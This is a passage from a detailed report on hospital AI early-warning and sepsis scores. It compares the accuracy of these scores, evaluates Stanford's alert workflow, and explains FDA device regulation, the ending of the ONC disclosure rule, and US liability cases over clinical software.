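A hospital considering a new use for the EDI could also choose a different score. The largest comparison, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), tested six scores on 362,926 stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals between 2019 and 2023. In 16,693 of those stays, a patient on an ordinary ward died or moved to intensive care. The EDI, the Rothman Index and eCART are proprietary AI models. NEWS, its revision NEWS2, and MEWS add up points for abnormal vital signs and similar observations, and staff can calculate them by hand.

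The researchers set each score's lower alert threshold so that its sensitivity was as close as possible to that of NEWS at 5 points. The last two columns count each hospital stay once.

| Score | AUROC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 107,208 | 13,719 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 |
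| EDI | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 |

NEWS found 370 more deteriorations than the EDI and set off alerts in 6,170 fewer stays. eCART did far better than either on false alarms. The researchers' affiliations include the University of Chicago and AgileMD, which makes eCART, so an independent group should repeat the eCART comparison. The conflict of interest matters less for the NEWS result because NEWS is free to use.

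At a higher threshold, the median warning time was one hour for the EDI, eight for NEWS and eleven for eCART. The researchers counted every missed case as zero hours of warning, and the EDI missed 46% of cases at that threshold, which by itself pulls its median close to zero. Most patients it did flag had more than an hour of warning.

The ranking of the scores is not settled. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that the EDI appeared to do better than NEWS in two other academic studies. One, at Vanderbilt University, counted calls to the rapid response team as deterioration, which would favour the EDI if staff made those calls because they had seen a high score. The Yale results could be biased against the EDI, because staff saw its live scores and may have prevented some of the predicted events, whereas the researchers calculated NEWS and eCART afterwards. This effect was probably small,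 however, because the results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts.

The EDI's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to about 0.85 across all published tests, and Patel and colleagues' pooled value was 0.79. As with the sepsis models, absolute values depend heavily on how each study counts repeated scores and defines a case. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025), eCART reached 0.834 and NEWS 0.766. Both were lower than at Yale, but the gap between them was almost the same. Comparing scores on the same patients is therefore more informative than comparing each score with a published figure.

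Hospitals can also build a replacement score for a new group of patients. Michigan's own deterioration model, PICTURE, had an AUROC of 0.849 among 607 COVID-19 hospitalisations, compared with 0.803 for the EDI. The gap was wider for predictions made at least a day before the event (0.808 against 0.740). PICTURE had the advantage of being tested at the hospital that developed it. Another Michigan model, which used only nine characteristics, also outperformed the EDI on COVID-19 patients, and researchers later tested it at 12 other hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

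The best score can depend on the decision as well as the patients. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* (Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared five scores in 50,645 Italian patients. NEWS ranked patients best, but another score, REMS, was better calibrated and had a higher positive predictive value. A hospital deciding whom to see first needs good ranking, but calibration matters more if it sends home everyone below a stated level of risk.

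### Stanford's bedside reviews

Stanford Hospital kept Epic's formula and designed its own response to the alerts. It first tested how well the score predicted emergencies 6 to 18 hours ahead in 6,232 of its patients, and chose a threshold of 65. At that threshold, roughly four alerts in five were false and the score missed four emergencies in five. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and the doctor. They met for a short structured discussion, used a checklist to look for causes of deterioration, and considered preventive steps. The programme did not require any particular treatment.

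Gallo and colleagues evaluated this on four general wards, where 9,938 adults stayed between January 2021 and November 2022. They could not simply compare patients who had alerts with those who did not, because the patients with alerts were sicker. They used a regression-discontinuity design, which relies on the arbitrariness of the cut-off. A patient whose highest score is 64.9 is almost the same as one who reaches 65.1, but only the latter gets the alert and the meeting. The researchers plotted the rate of emergencies against the highest score, fitted one line on each side of 65, and measured the gap where the lines met the threshold:

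Effect at 65 = average outcome just above 65 − average outcome just below 65

If nothing else changes abruptly at a score of 65, the gap is the programme's effect on patients with that score. The main analysis used the 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold, and gave more weight to those closer to it.

| Outcome | Estimated change, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
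|---|---|---|
| Rapid response call, intensive care transfer or cardiac arrest | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| The same outcomes or death in hospital | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Intensive care transfer alone | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Death in hospital alone | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

The first row suggests about one fewer emergency for every ten patients near the threshold, but the true figure could be one in five or close to none. When the researchers included patients more than 9 points from the threshold, the interval extended past zero. The estimate for deaths is too imprecise to show whether there was a benefit. The main outcome, the count of emergencies, could also fall without patients getting any healthier, because a doctor already at the bedside for the review may not need to call the rapid response team. The drop in intensive care transfers would be more convincing, but it was not statistically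 significant on its own.

Checks on the method make it unlikely that something peculiar to a score of 65 produced the result. Patients' age, other illnesses and the timing of their highest score showed no jump at that score. Among patients whose scores staff could not see, emergencies showed no significant jump there either (2.7 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1).

Gallo and colleagues say they evaluated the model, the alert and the shared workflow as a package. The score alone can't be credited with the result, because patients on either side of the threshold had nearly identical scores but received different responses. The EDI selected the patients, and the study did not compare it with any other way of selecting them. The same meeting triggered by NEWS might have worked as well or better. A hospital could test this by giving all its wards the same bedside review and randomly assigning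 which score triggers it. Stanford's study plan, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021), had already treated the model and the work around it as a single "AI-enabled work system".

Evidence on responses to other warning scores is mixed. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, a 2026 overview of reviews, found that the scores predict deterioration moderately well but that evidence of better outcomes for patients is limited and inconsistent. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reported fewer cardiac arrests when staff responded to alerts from a different AI model, but its comparison favours the alerts even if they had no effect. Of 2,906 patients with an alert, 1.06% of those whom staff reassessed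 or treated within 24 hours had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest. The groups depended on what staff did after the alert, so a patient whose heart stopped an hour later, before anyone had come, would have been counted among the rest.

Stanford's threshold of 65 would have picked up only 30% of deteriorations at Yale, according to Edelson and colleagues. A hospital that copied the programme with a lower threshold would also review patients with lower scores, and Stanford's study does not show whether a review helps those patients.

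## What does US device regulation say about hospitals that change how software is used?

American device law mainly governs the companies that make and sell medical products. It limits what they may sell and what they may claim about it, but leaves hospitals much freer in how they use what they buy. Two legal questions matter for a hospital like Stanford, which chose its own threshold for the EDI and designed its own response. The first is whether the software is a medical device, and the second is whether a hospital can change software so much that it legally becomes its manufacturer.

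### The maker's intended use

A product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer this intent from labels, advertising, remarks by sales staff, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale, without establishing what the company privately hoped. A hospital's own plans for the product do not affect its intended use unless the hospital is also the maker.

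The consequences of departing from the intended use therefore depend partly on whether the hospital or the company started it. Suppose a company is authorised to sell a deterioration alert for adults, and a children's hospital switches it on for its own patients. Under the regulation's wording since 2021, a company's knowledge that healthcare providers use its authorised product in this way does not by itself create a new intended use. But if the company's sales staff recommend the alert to children's hospitals, that is evidence of a new intended use, and the company may need a new authorisation.

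It is harder to say when a specific use falls outside a general claim. Epic encouraged hospitals to use the EDI for COVID-19 patients in 2020, and a broad claim about detecting deterioration in hospital patients arguably already covers them. The FDA is still developing guidance on this question, listed as "General/Specific Intended Use" in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also bars the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with a patient. Congress left the practice of medicine to the states, which license and discipline doctors. A device's label covers only the uses that a company chose to test and submit, so a doctor may have good reason to go beyond it. In its 2022 letter about stroke-triage software, the FDA stayed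 within this limit by warning providers without ordering them to stop. Patients harmed by use beyond the label can still sue, under separate rules.

This protection fits hospital software awkwardly. Congress wrote it for a practitioner treating a patient, whereas a sepsis model scores everyone on a ward every 15 minutes using settings chosen by a committee. A doctor who consults an adult score for one 17-year-old is exercising the kind of judgement Congress had in mind, but a hospital that turns the score on for every child decides before any doctor has seen the patients. The protection also applies only to legally marketed devices, so it does not clearly protect a hospital whose software needed authorisation and never received it.

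Davis argues in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* that current law does not support the proper use of these devices. She doubts that nonbinding guidance is the right way to control off-label use, and proposes combining formal federal rules, state procedures and private regulation.

### Four tests for decision-support software

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports doctors' decisions is not a device if it passes all four of the Act's tests. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) explains how the agency applies them. The FDA issued the revised text on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January.

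| Test | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system | A single blood pressure reading | Readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | A radiologist's written report | The scan itself |
| It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations | A ranked list of treatment options | An alarm for one specific condition |
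| The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software | Treatment options shown with the guideline and the patient's matching details | A warning that calls for immediate action |

The FDA gives two examples that closely resemble the tools in the hospital studies. The first is software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alert a health professional. The FDA classes this as a device because it fails the third or fourth test. The second is software that uses hourly measurements of heart rate and pulse oximetry, which estimates blood oxygen, to identify signs of deterioration and alert staff. It is also a device, and it fails the first two tests as well, because the FDA regards the hourly readings as a pattern.

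The fourth test is the hardest for an urgent alert to pass. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails it because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. A nurse may act on a wrong alert, or fail to help a sick patient because no alert came. The bias is stronger when the nurse has less time to weigh other information. A developer cannot make such software pass by explaining its model better.

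Whether less urgent software counts as a device depends heavily on how well it is explained. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended use, intended users, patient population and inputs, and describe the development data and validation results well enough for doctors to judge whether these apply to their patients. In one of the agency's examples, a tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and clearly states its purpose, users and population. The tool still counts as a device because doctors cannot see which inputs it uses, how the cases were distributed across the sites, or what drove a particular recommendation.

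### Epic's models and the authorised alternatives

The guidance names no commercial products, so a hospital has to compare its own software with the examples. ESM v2 is very close to the sepsis example. It comes with a suggested threshold of 25, and its main use is to warn staff. Epic would therefore have a weak argument if it replied that it supplies only a score and that the hospital turns the score into an alarm by choosing the threshold.

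The EDI's formula uses only the latest value of each of its 31 measurements, and the FDA says that routine vital signs taken at separate moments generally do not form a pattern. The EDI might therefore pass the first test, which the hourly oximetry tool fails. In 2020, an Epic developer also described the score as an aid to clinicians' judgement, not a substitute for it, which resembles the wording of the third test. But the EDI still fails the fourth test, because a warning that a patient may soon need intensive care is time-critical.

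These comparisons show what position the FDA would probably take, but they do not settle the legal status of either model. The agency calls its guidance non-binding, and a developer could defend a different reading of the statute in court.

In April 2024 the FDA authorised a similar tool, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which combines laboratory results with other patient data to help diagnose sepsis. The FDA has also cleared eCART for identifying deterioration in ward patients. In the Yale comparison, eCART had fewer false alarms than the EDI. A hospital that buys either product gets a label that specifies its authorised use.

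### Did the 2026 guidance loosen oversight?

Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The most important change concerns software that gives a single answer. The 2022 guidance counted a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, so software that produced one failed the third test. The new text omits that statement. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests, the FDA will use "enforcement discretion", meaning that the software is still a device but the agency chooses not to enforce the requirements.

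In the examples, whether the FDA regulates a tool often depends on the time frame of its prediction. A tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can receive enforcement discretion, but the FDA will regulate the same tool if it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours. Likewise, the agency would leave alone a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but would regulate one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate care.

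The argument for the change is partly practical. The law firm Covington points out that the 2022 approach seemed to require a list of options in every case, even if only one made clinical sense. Developers also struggled with the old disclosure recommendations, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes as virtually impossible to meet. The new text allows a summary of the method and warns against overloading doctors with information.

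Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers writing for an FDA law blog, also criticize the FDA for not asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. They accept that the agency has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores can endanger patients if they aren't properly validated. Covington sees no fundamental shift toward deregulation, because many old policies remain, including the regulation of time-critical tools.

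The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the new text affects some kinds of software more than others. It changes little for sepsis and deterioration alerts but loosens oversight of predictions over longer periods. For example, a model like the one described earlier, which estimates the risk of a lung-disease flare-up over 12 months, has a much better chance of avoiding FDA review than it had under the 2022 text.

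Such a model could also end up in urgent use. For example, an emergency department might use the 12-month risk to decide which patients can go home tonight. The FDA may have not regulated the model because its intended use was not urgent, but the agency considers the new use too urgent for unregulated software. The developer's intended use has not changed, however, and the FDA does not regulate doctors' decisions, so a hospital that makes this kind of change cannot assume that anyone has checked the new use.

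The FDA has not said how far into the future a prediction must extend to qualify for enforcement discretion, or defined "time-critical". It can also withdraw its discretion, so a hospital should not assume that a tool that is free from review now will remain so.

### When a hospital retrains or builds a model

Repurposing a product leaves it unchanged, but a hospital that retrains a model or builds its own is doing a manufacturer's work. Under 21 CFR 807.65(d), however, licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice do not have to register with the FDA as device establishments.

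This exemption also affects premarket notification, which a company must send the FDA before selling most moderate-risk devices. The duty to notify applies to those who must register and who plan to put the device into commercial distribution, which broadly means holding or offering it for sale. A doctor who modifies a device for her own patients does not have to register and is not distributing it commercially, so she does not have to notify the FDA. According to BioWorld, many American health facilities use algorithms tailored to their own patients, which avoids FDA regulation because the algorithms are not commercially distributed.

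The exemption removes the duty to register, but it does not change whether software is a device. A sepsis alert built in-house still matches the FDA's example of a device, and other parts of the law could still apply to it. It is also unclear how far an exemption written for individual practitioners extends to a hospital with a data-science department.

| What the hospital does | Argument for exemption | Difficulty |
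|---|---|---|
| Builds a model and uses it on its own patients | Nobody sells the model | The exemption covers licensed practitioners, and a hospital's data scientists are usually not licensed |
| Shares one model among nine hospitals in the same group | Transfers within one company do not count as commercial distribution | Nine hospitals are a long way from one practitioner's own practice |
| Retrains a purchased model without the developer's approval | The altered version stays inside the hospital | Any FDA authorisation covers the developer's version |
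| Sells its model to another health system | Hard to find one | This is commercial distribution |

Since 2000 the FDA has held hospitals that clean and reuse single-use devices to manufacturers' requirements, so hospitals are not automatically exempt from device regulation. In 2024 the agency tried to extend that regulation to tests that laboratories design and run in-house, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025, holding that these tests are professional services, not devices. A hospital could similarly argue that its prediction model is part of its clinical service, but a court might disagree because a program that interrupts nurses with alerts differs from a laboratory test.

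Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate set of rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports his argument that these systems should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan. Limiting the rules to academic centres makes sense if the rules rely on a hospital's own scientific staff. It would leave community hospitals with the present uncertainty, though they may have just as much reason to adapt software that a developer tested elsewhere.

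The present rules depend heavily on whether a model is distributed outside the hospital that built it, which is a poor guide to its safety. A hospital that replaced its purchased alert with a worse model, trained on too few local patients, would probably attract less attention from the FDA than a company selling a better one. But a hospital-built model affects fewer patients, and its makers can see the results directly if they look for them.

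### Agreeing on changes in advance

When developers submit a product to the FDA, they can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the model. If the FDA authorises the product with its plan, the developer can make the listed changes without another marketing submission. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects.

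Plans are available through all three usual routes to market: 510(k) clearance, for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale; De Novo classification, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices.

Here is how a developer might seek authorisation for a sepsis model that, like ESM v2, is meant to learn from each hospital's records.

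The developer first specifies that local training may change the questions in the model's decision trees and the numbers at the ends of the branches, but not the inputs, the definition of sepsis, the training settings or the adult patient population. Each hospital will also choose a new alert threshold, because retraining changes the scale of the scores.

Next, the developer specifies the method. The plan could require a minimum number of local sepsis cases, training on older visits and a silent trial on newer ones. It would also set limits the new version has to meet. At a threshold that finds 60% of sepsis cases, the model might need a specificity of at least 85%, with separate checks for patients over 70 and other large groups.

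The developer then assesses the possible benefits and harms. Local training may reduce false alarms, but it may lead the model to reproduce past treatment decisions or perform worse for groups that are rare in the local records. The plan should describe how the tests would reveal these problems and how staff would return to the previous version. The FDA reviews all of this before the product goes on sale.

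When a hospital's retrained version passes, the developer can release it and record the results. If it fails, the hospital keeps its current version. This plan would not cover adding antibiotic orders to the inputs, predicting SEP-1 cases instead of Sepsis-3 cases, or extending the model to children. The developer would need to consider a new submission for any of these changes.

Choosing the limits is difficult. Michigan's tuned copy of ESM v2 had a specificity of 83% at 60% sensitivity, so it would fail if the minimum specificity were 85%. Michigan would then have to keep the untuned model, which might be even less accurate there. A better rule would compare the retrained model with the base model on the same patients.

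Small hospitals would also have too few cases to tell whether a model had met a limit such as 60% sensitivity. If a model found 60% of the 102 sepsis cases at Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. A plan would have to let small hospitals either pool their data with similar hospitals or keep the standard version.

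The plan is part of the developer's marketing submission, so the permission to make the changes belongs to the developer. A hospital could do much of the work, as Mass General Brigham did with ESM v2, if the plan allows it and the developer keeps control of the result. A hospital that retrains the model on its own initiative cannot use the plan, even if it follows the same steps, and has to rely instead on the uncertain exemption for practitioners.

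The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life was still a draft in October 2026. The draft, published in January 2025, covers what developers should include in a submission and how they should manage a product afterward. The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with draft guidance on generative AI.

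Generative AI has revived the argument about who should do the checking. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers' groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The sepsis studies support only part of that claim. Developers know most about how their software works, but Michigan could not tell from Epic's own figures how ESM v1 would perform on its patients.

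### The disclosure rule that ends in December 2026

Another federal rule has required developers of certified electronic health records to give hospitals information about predictive tools, whether or not the FDA regulates the tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme, which is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. The disclosure requirement took effect on 1 January 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023).

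The rule covers any technology that learns relationships from data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that this definition does not depend on the tool's purpose or level of risk. It can therefore include non-urgent or administrative predictions that the FDA would not regulate.

Developers must make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool supplied with certified software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists their main subjects: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and how it is maintained and monitored. The attributes include uses the developer considers unsuitable. Developers must also apply risk management to these tools. A hospital that plans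 to depart from a tool's intended use can check the plan against this record first.

ONC has now decided to abolish both requirements. It originally proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise 7, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still ends the AI disclosures. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Until then, developers still have to provide the information.

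ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that fewer requirements will give developers more time for providers' needs and bring more competitors into the market. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC's reasons for removing the AI disclosure requirements were that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

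Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some replied that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a strong objection, because a document that doctors don't open during a shift may still help a committee choose a sepsis model. But the requirement had been in force for less than two years, and neither side has shown whether it changed what hospitals bought or how their patients fared.

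Leaving safety to the FDA works only for software the FDA oversees. The agency says sepsis alerts are devices, so in principle they remain covered. Nonalgorithmic points out that many other decision-support tools in health records fall outside device review, and that only the nondiscrimination rule will then apply to them at the federal level. The two changes of 2026 also reinforce each other, because a slow risk score that newly benefits from the FDA's enforcement discretion will lose its compulsory disclosures in the same year.

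Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the 31 attributes at purchase and again with every update. A large health system may be able to insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is less able to measure the model's performance itself.

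## Who is liable in the United States when an adapted tool harms a patient?

The FDA leaves hospitals largely free to change how they use software, but the family of a patient who dies after such a change can still sue under state law. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so lawyers predict the outcome mainly from older rules on negligence and defective products.

Imagine a hospital whose sepsis model performs like the one at Mass General Brigham. The developer advises a threshold of 9, but nurses complain about false alarms, and the hospital raises the threshold until the model finds only 60% of cases. By the figures given earlier, for every 1,000 patients this spares staff 117 false alarms but misses seven more patients with sepsis. One of the seven is a man whose score peaks between the two thresholds, so no alert fires. His doctor treats him for a milder illness, and he dies.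 His family could sue the doctor, the hospital and the developer, and might win against more than one.

### The doctor

Malpractice claims remain the main legal route for AI-related injuries, according to Chambers' guide for lawyers, *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026). The patient must prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and harm. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) explains that courts generally decide whether a doctor breached the duty by asking what other specialists would have done. If a competent doctor would have recognised sepsis from the patient's pulse, temperature and blood tests, the missing alert is a weak defence. The defence is stronger if the hospital had taught its doctors to rely on the alerts and never told them about the new threshold.

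Healthcare providers are the liable party in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that overruling a correct AI is especially risky legally for a doctor. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) describes a randomised study, published in NEJM AI in 2025, about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants were more likely to find the radiologist liable if an AI had flagged the abnormality, but less likely to side with the patient if they learned the AI's error rates. In a second study, in Nature Health, mock jurors viewed a radiologist more favourably for reading the scan without the AI before reading it again with the AI. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, suggests that people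 overestimate how accurate AI is.

These studies concern doctors who disagreed with an AI's finding, but the imagined doctor received no alert. Error rates could still matter at her trial. At the higher threshold, about 12 of every 913 patients without an alert had sepsis, so her lawyer could tell the jury that nearly 99% of patients without an alert did not have it. The family's lawyer could reply that the same model missed 12 of 29 patients with sepsis. Both figures are correct, but a jury that heard only one would be misled.

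### The hospital

A hospital can also be negligent itself in how it selects, installs and supervises a tool or trains staff to use it. The family has a more direct claim here, because the hospital chose the threshold.

An injured patient's claim need not be for malpractice. Mello and Guha describe *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which the plaintiffs alleged that a hospital had failed to update a surgical microscope's software. They could sue for ordinary negligence because the software managed administrative functions. The distinction can affect how much a family recovers, since some states, including Virginia, limit malpractice damages.

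Ignoring the developer's advice would count against the hospital but would not by itself prove negligence. The hospital would have a reasonable defence if it had measured the model on its own patients, found that nurses were ignoring most alerts at 9, and recorded why it expected fewer alerts to work better. The defence would be much weaker if a manager had simply responded to complaints.

The family must also show that an alert would probably have saved the patient. The hospital could point out that alerts often come late and that staff don't always act on them, but that defence is awkward for a hospital that relied on those alerts to keep patients safe.

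### The developer

The most useful precedent on the developer's liability is *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), a ruling under Virginia law by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 2016 a surgeon ordered continuous oxygen monitoring for Michael Taylor, aged 25, after removing his gall bladder. She chose "once" from a menu in Cerner's ordering software, which set the start time to a default of 10 a.m. the next day. The hospital had chosen that default to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m., the time she had entered the order, and the hospital could not change that display. A second screen gave the correct start time, but she approved all 30 of her orders as a group without seeing it. Taylor went unmonitored overnight, stopped breathing properly the next morning and suffered brain damage.

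His grandmother settled with the hospital and sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial court ruled for Cerner in 2020, partly because the hospital had configured the software after buying it. The appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one and sent the case to trial. The appeals court did not find Cerner liable, and its opinion is not binding precedent, but the opinion shows how the developer's usual defences might work in the imagined case.

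Alteration after sale is the strongest of them. Under Virginia law, a maker is liable only if the danger existed when the product left its hands. Yeary (2020), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, compared the hospital's settings to modifications that owners make to cars. The appeals court found that Cerner had built both features that misled the surgeon, the order screen and the group approval. The imagined developer is in a better position because the hospital raised the threshold itself. The family would have to identify a fault in the original design, such as a screen that did not show doctors that the threshold had changed. If the hospital had retrained the model without permission, the developer could argue that the faulty version was no longer its product.

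A developer can also argue misuse, but Virginia makes a manufacturer responsible for dangers in any foreseeable use. A company that supplies an adjustable threshold would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a hospital adjusting it. A manual that warns against high thresholds is further evidence that the developer foresaw the problem. The same warning helps the developer against a claim that it failed to disclose the danger, provided it reached the people the developer had a duty to warn. In Lowe, those people included the surgeon as well as the hospital that bought the software. A doctor elsewhere had complained of a similar problem in 2009, and the court treated the complaint as evidence that Cerner knew of the danger.

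Under the learned-intermediary rule, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who decides what is right for the patient. Chambers suggests the rule may protect developers when clinicians independently evaluate an AI's output. The rule fits the imagined case poorly because the doctor received no output to evaluate.

Finally, the developer could blame the hospital or the doctor. Virginia law allows an injury to have several legal causes, so the family need not rule out their mistakes. To avoid liability this way, the developer would have to prove that its own negligence did not contribute even slightly. Judge Wilkinson, who dissented in Lowe, thought this was unfair to Cerner because staff had used the software for six years without mishap, and on the day of the injury they missed a scheduled check of Taylor's vital signs. He also feared that such lawsuits would discourage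 products that make patients safer. The staff's mistakes were serious, but they don't explain why the order screen showed the wrong start time.

### The case review and Sampson v. HeartWise

Mello and Guha screened 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, in medicine and elsewhere. The decisions fell into three groups: faults in software that manages care or resources, as in Lowe; harm after doctors consult software about a patient; and failures of software inside devices such as infusion pumps and surgical robots.

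Plaintiffs often lost because they could not identify a specific design defect. Showing that the software gave a wrong answer was not enough, and an opaque model makes it harder to show why it gave that answer. Software can also work well for some patients and badly for others, which makes it difficult to prove that a doctor should have distrusted it in a particular case. The courts did not appear to distinguish AI from ordinary software. Published decisions are an incomplete record because many claims settle privately, as the one against Taylor's hospital did.

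*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in May 2023, comes closest to a dispute about using a tool on the wrong patients. Joshua Sampson, 29, wanted to know whether he had inherited the heart defect that killed his father. A clinic gave him a set of screening tests licensed from HeartWise, whose software reported his heart ultrasound as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of a different congenital heart condition.

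His widow's negligence claim against HeartWise failed. The licence left final decisions about patient care to the clinic, and the court held that interpreting scans, making diagnoses and referring patients were the doctors' responsibility. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and supplying accurate criteria, but the widow had not alleged an error in either. Her own cardiology expert testified that the programme was built for people in their 50s and that the clinic should never have used it on a 29-year-old.

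The ruling gives developers only limited protection. The widow's complaint did not allege negligent design, so the court did not decide whether such a claim could succeed. The court also revived her fraud claim against HeartWise because a jury could find that the company's website had helped persuade Sampson to take the tests. A licence that assigns decisions to doctors may therefore not protect a developer that oversells its product to patients.

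The court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on procedural grounds, because nobody had properly put those claims before the trial judge. Mello and Guha instead present the case as going ahead on the theory that the doctors should have questioned the software's result. The decision does not establish how far a doctor may rely on such a report.

### Whether software is a product

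The family might prefer a claim in strict liability, under which a manufacturer is responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Such claims require a product, and courts have often doubted that software is one. Most decisions, and two influential summaries of American tort law, suggest that computerised information is not a product, according to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023). One court in Mello and Guha's review also worried that liability for an algorithm could infringe free speech. Lowe did not settle whether software is a product because, as Boranian (2022) points out, nobody in that case seems to have disputed that it was.

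A later ruling, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, went further. A mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that software falls outside strict product liability, but in May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the claim, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The ruling covers only alleged defects in the app's design, not the ideas the app expresses. Other courts may disagree, and National Law Review reports that OpenAI has described ChatGPT in litigation as a "software based service".

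If other courts adopt this distinction, the family would have a stronger case challenging the design of the alert than the accuracy of the score. A screen that hides a changed threshold resembles a design defect, while a risk score that turns out too low is closer to mistaken information.

### When the hospital follows the instructions

Suppose that the hospital keeps the developer's threshold, even though its own silent trial showed that the model misses two-thirds of sepsis cases, as ESM v1 did at Michigan. A patient dies after the model misses another case. The hospital can show that it used the product as directed, but its duty is to act reasonably, and it knew that the directions did not work for its patients.

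Lowe supports this reasoning by analogy. The federal programme for health-record software had certified that Cerner's product had a safety-enhanced design, but the family could still rely on industry standards and users' reasonable expectations. Cerner's knowledge of the earlier complaint also counted against the company. Both points concern a developer, but a jury could treat a hospital's internal report of poor results similarly.

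A hospital cannot safely avoid this problem by not testing the tool, because supervision is part of the hospital's own duty. Professional guidance increasingly describes what that supervision involves. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance is voluntary, but Chambers expects it to become a de facto standard.

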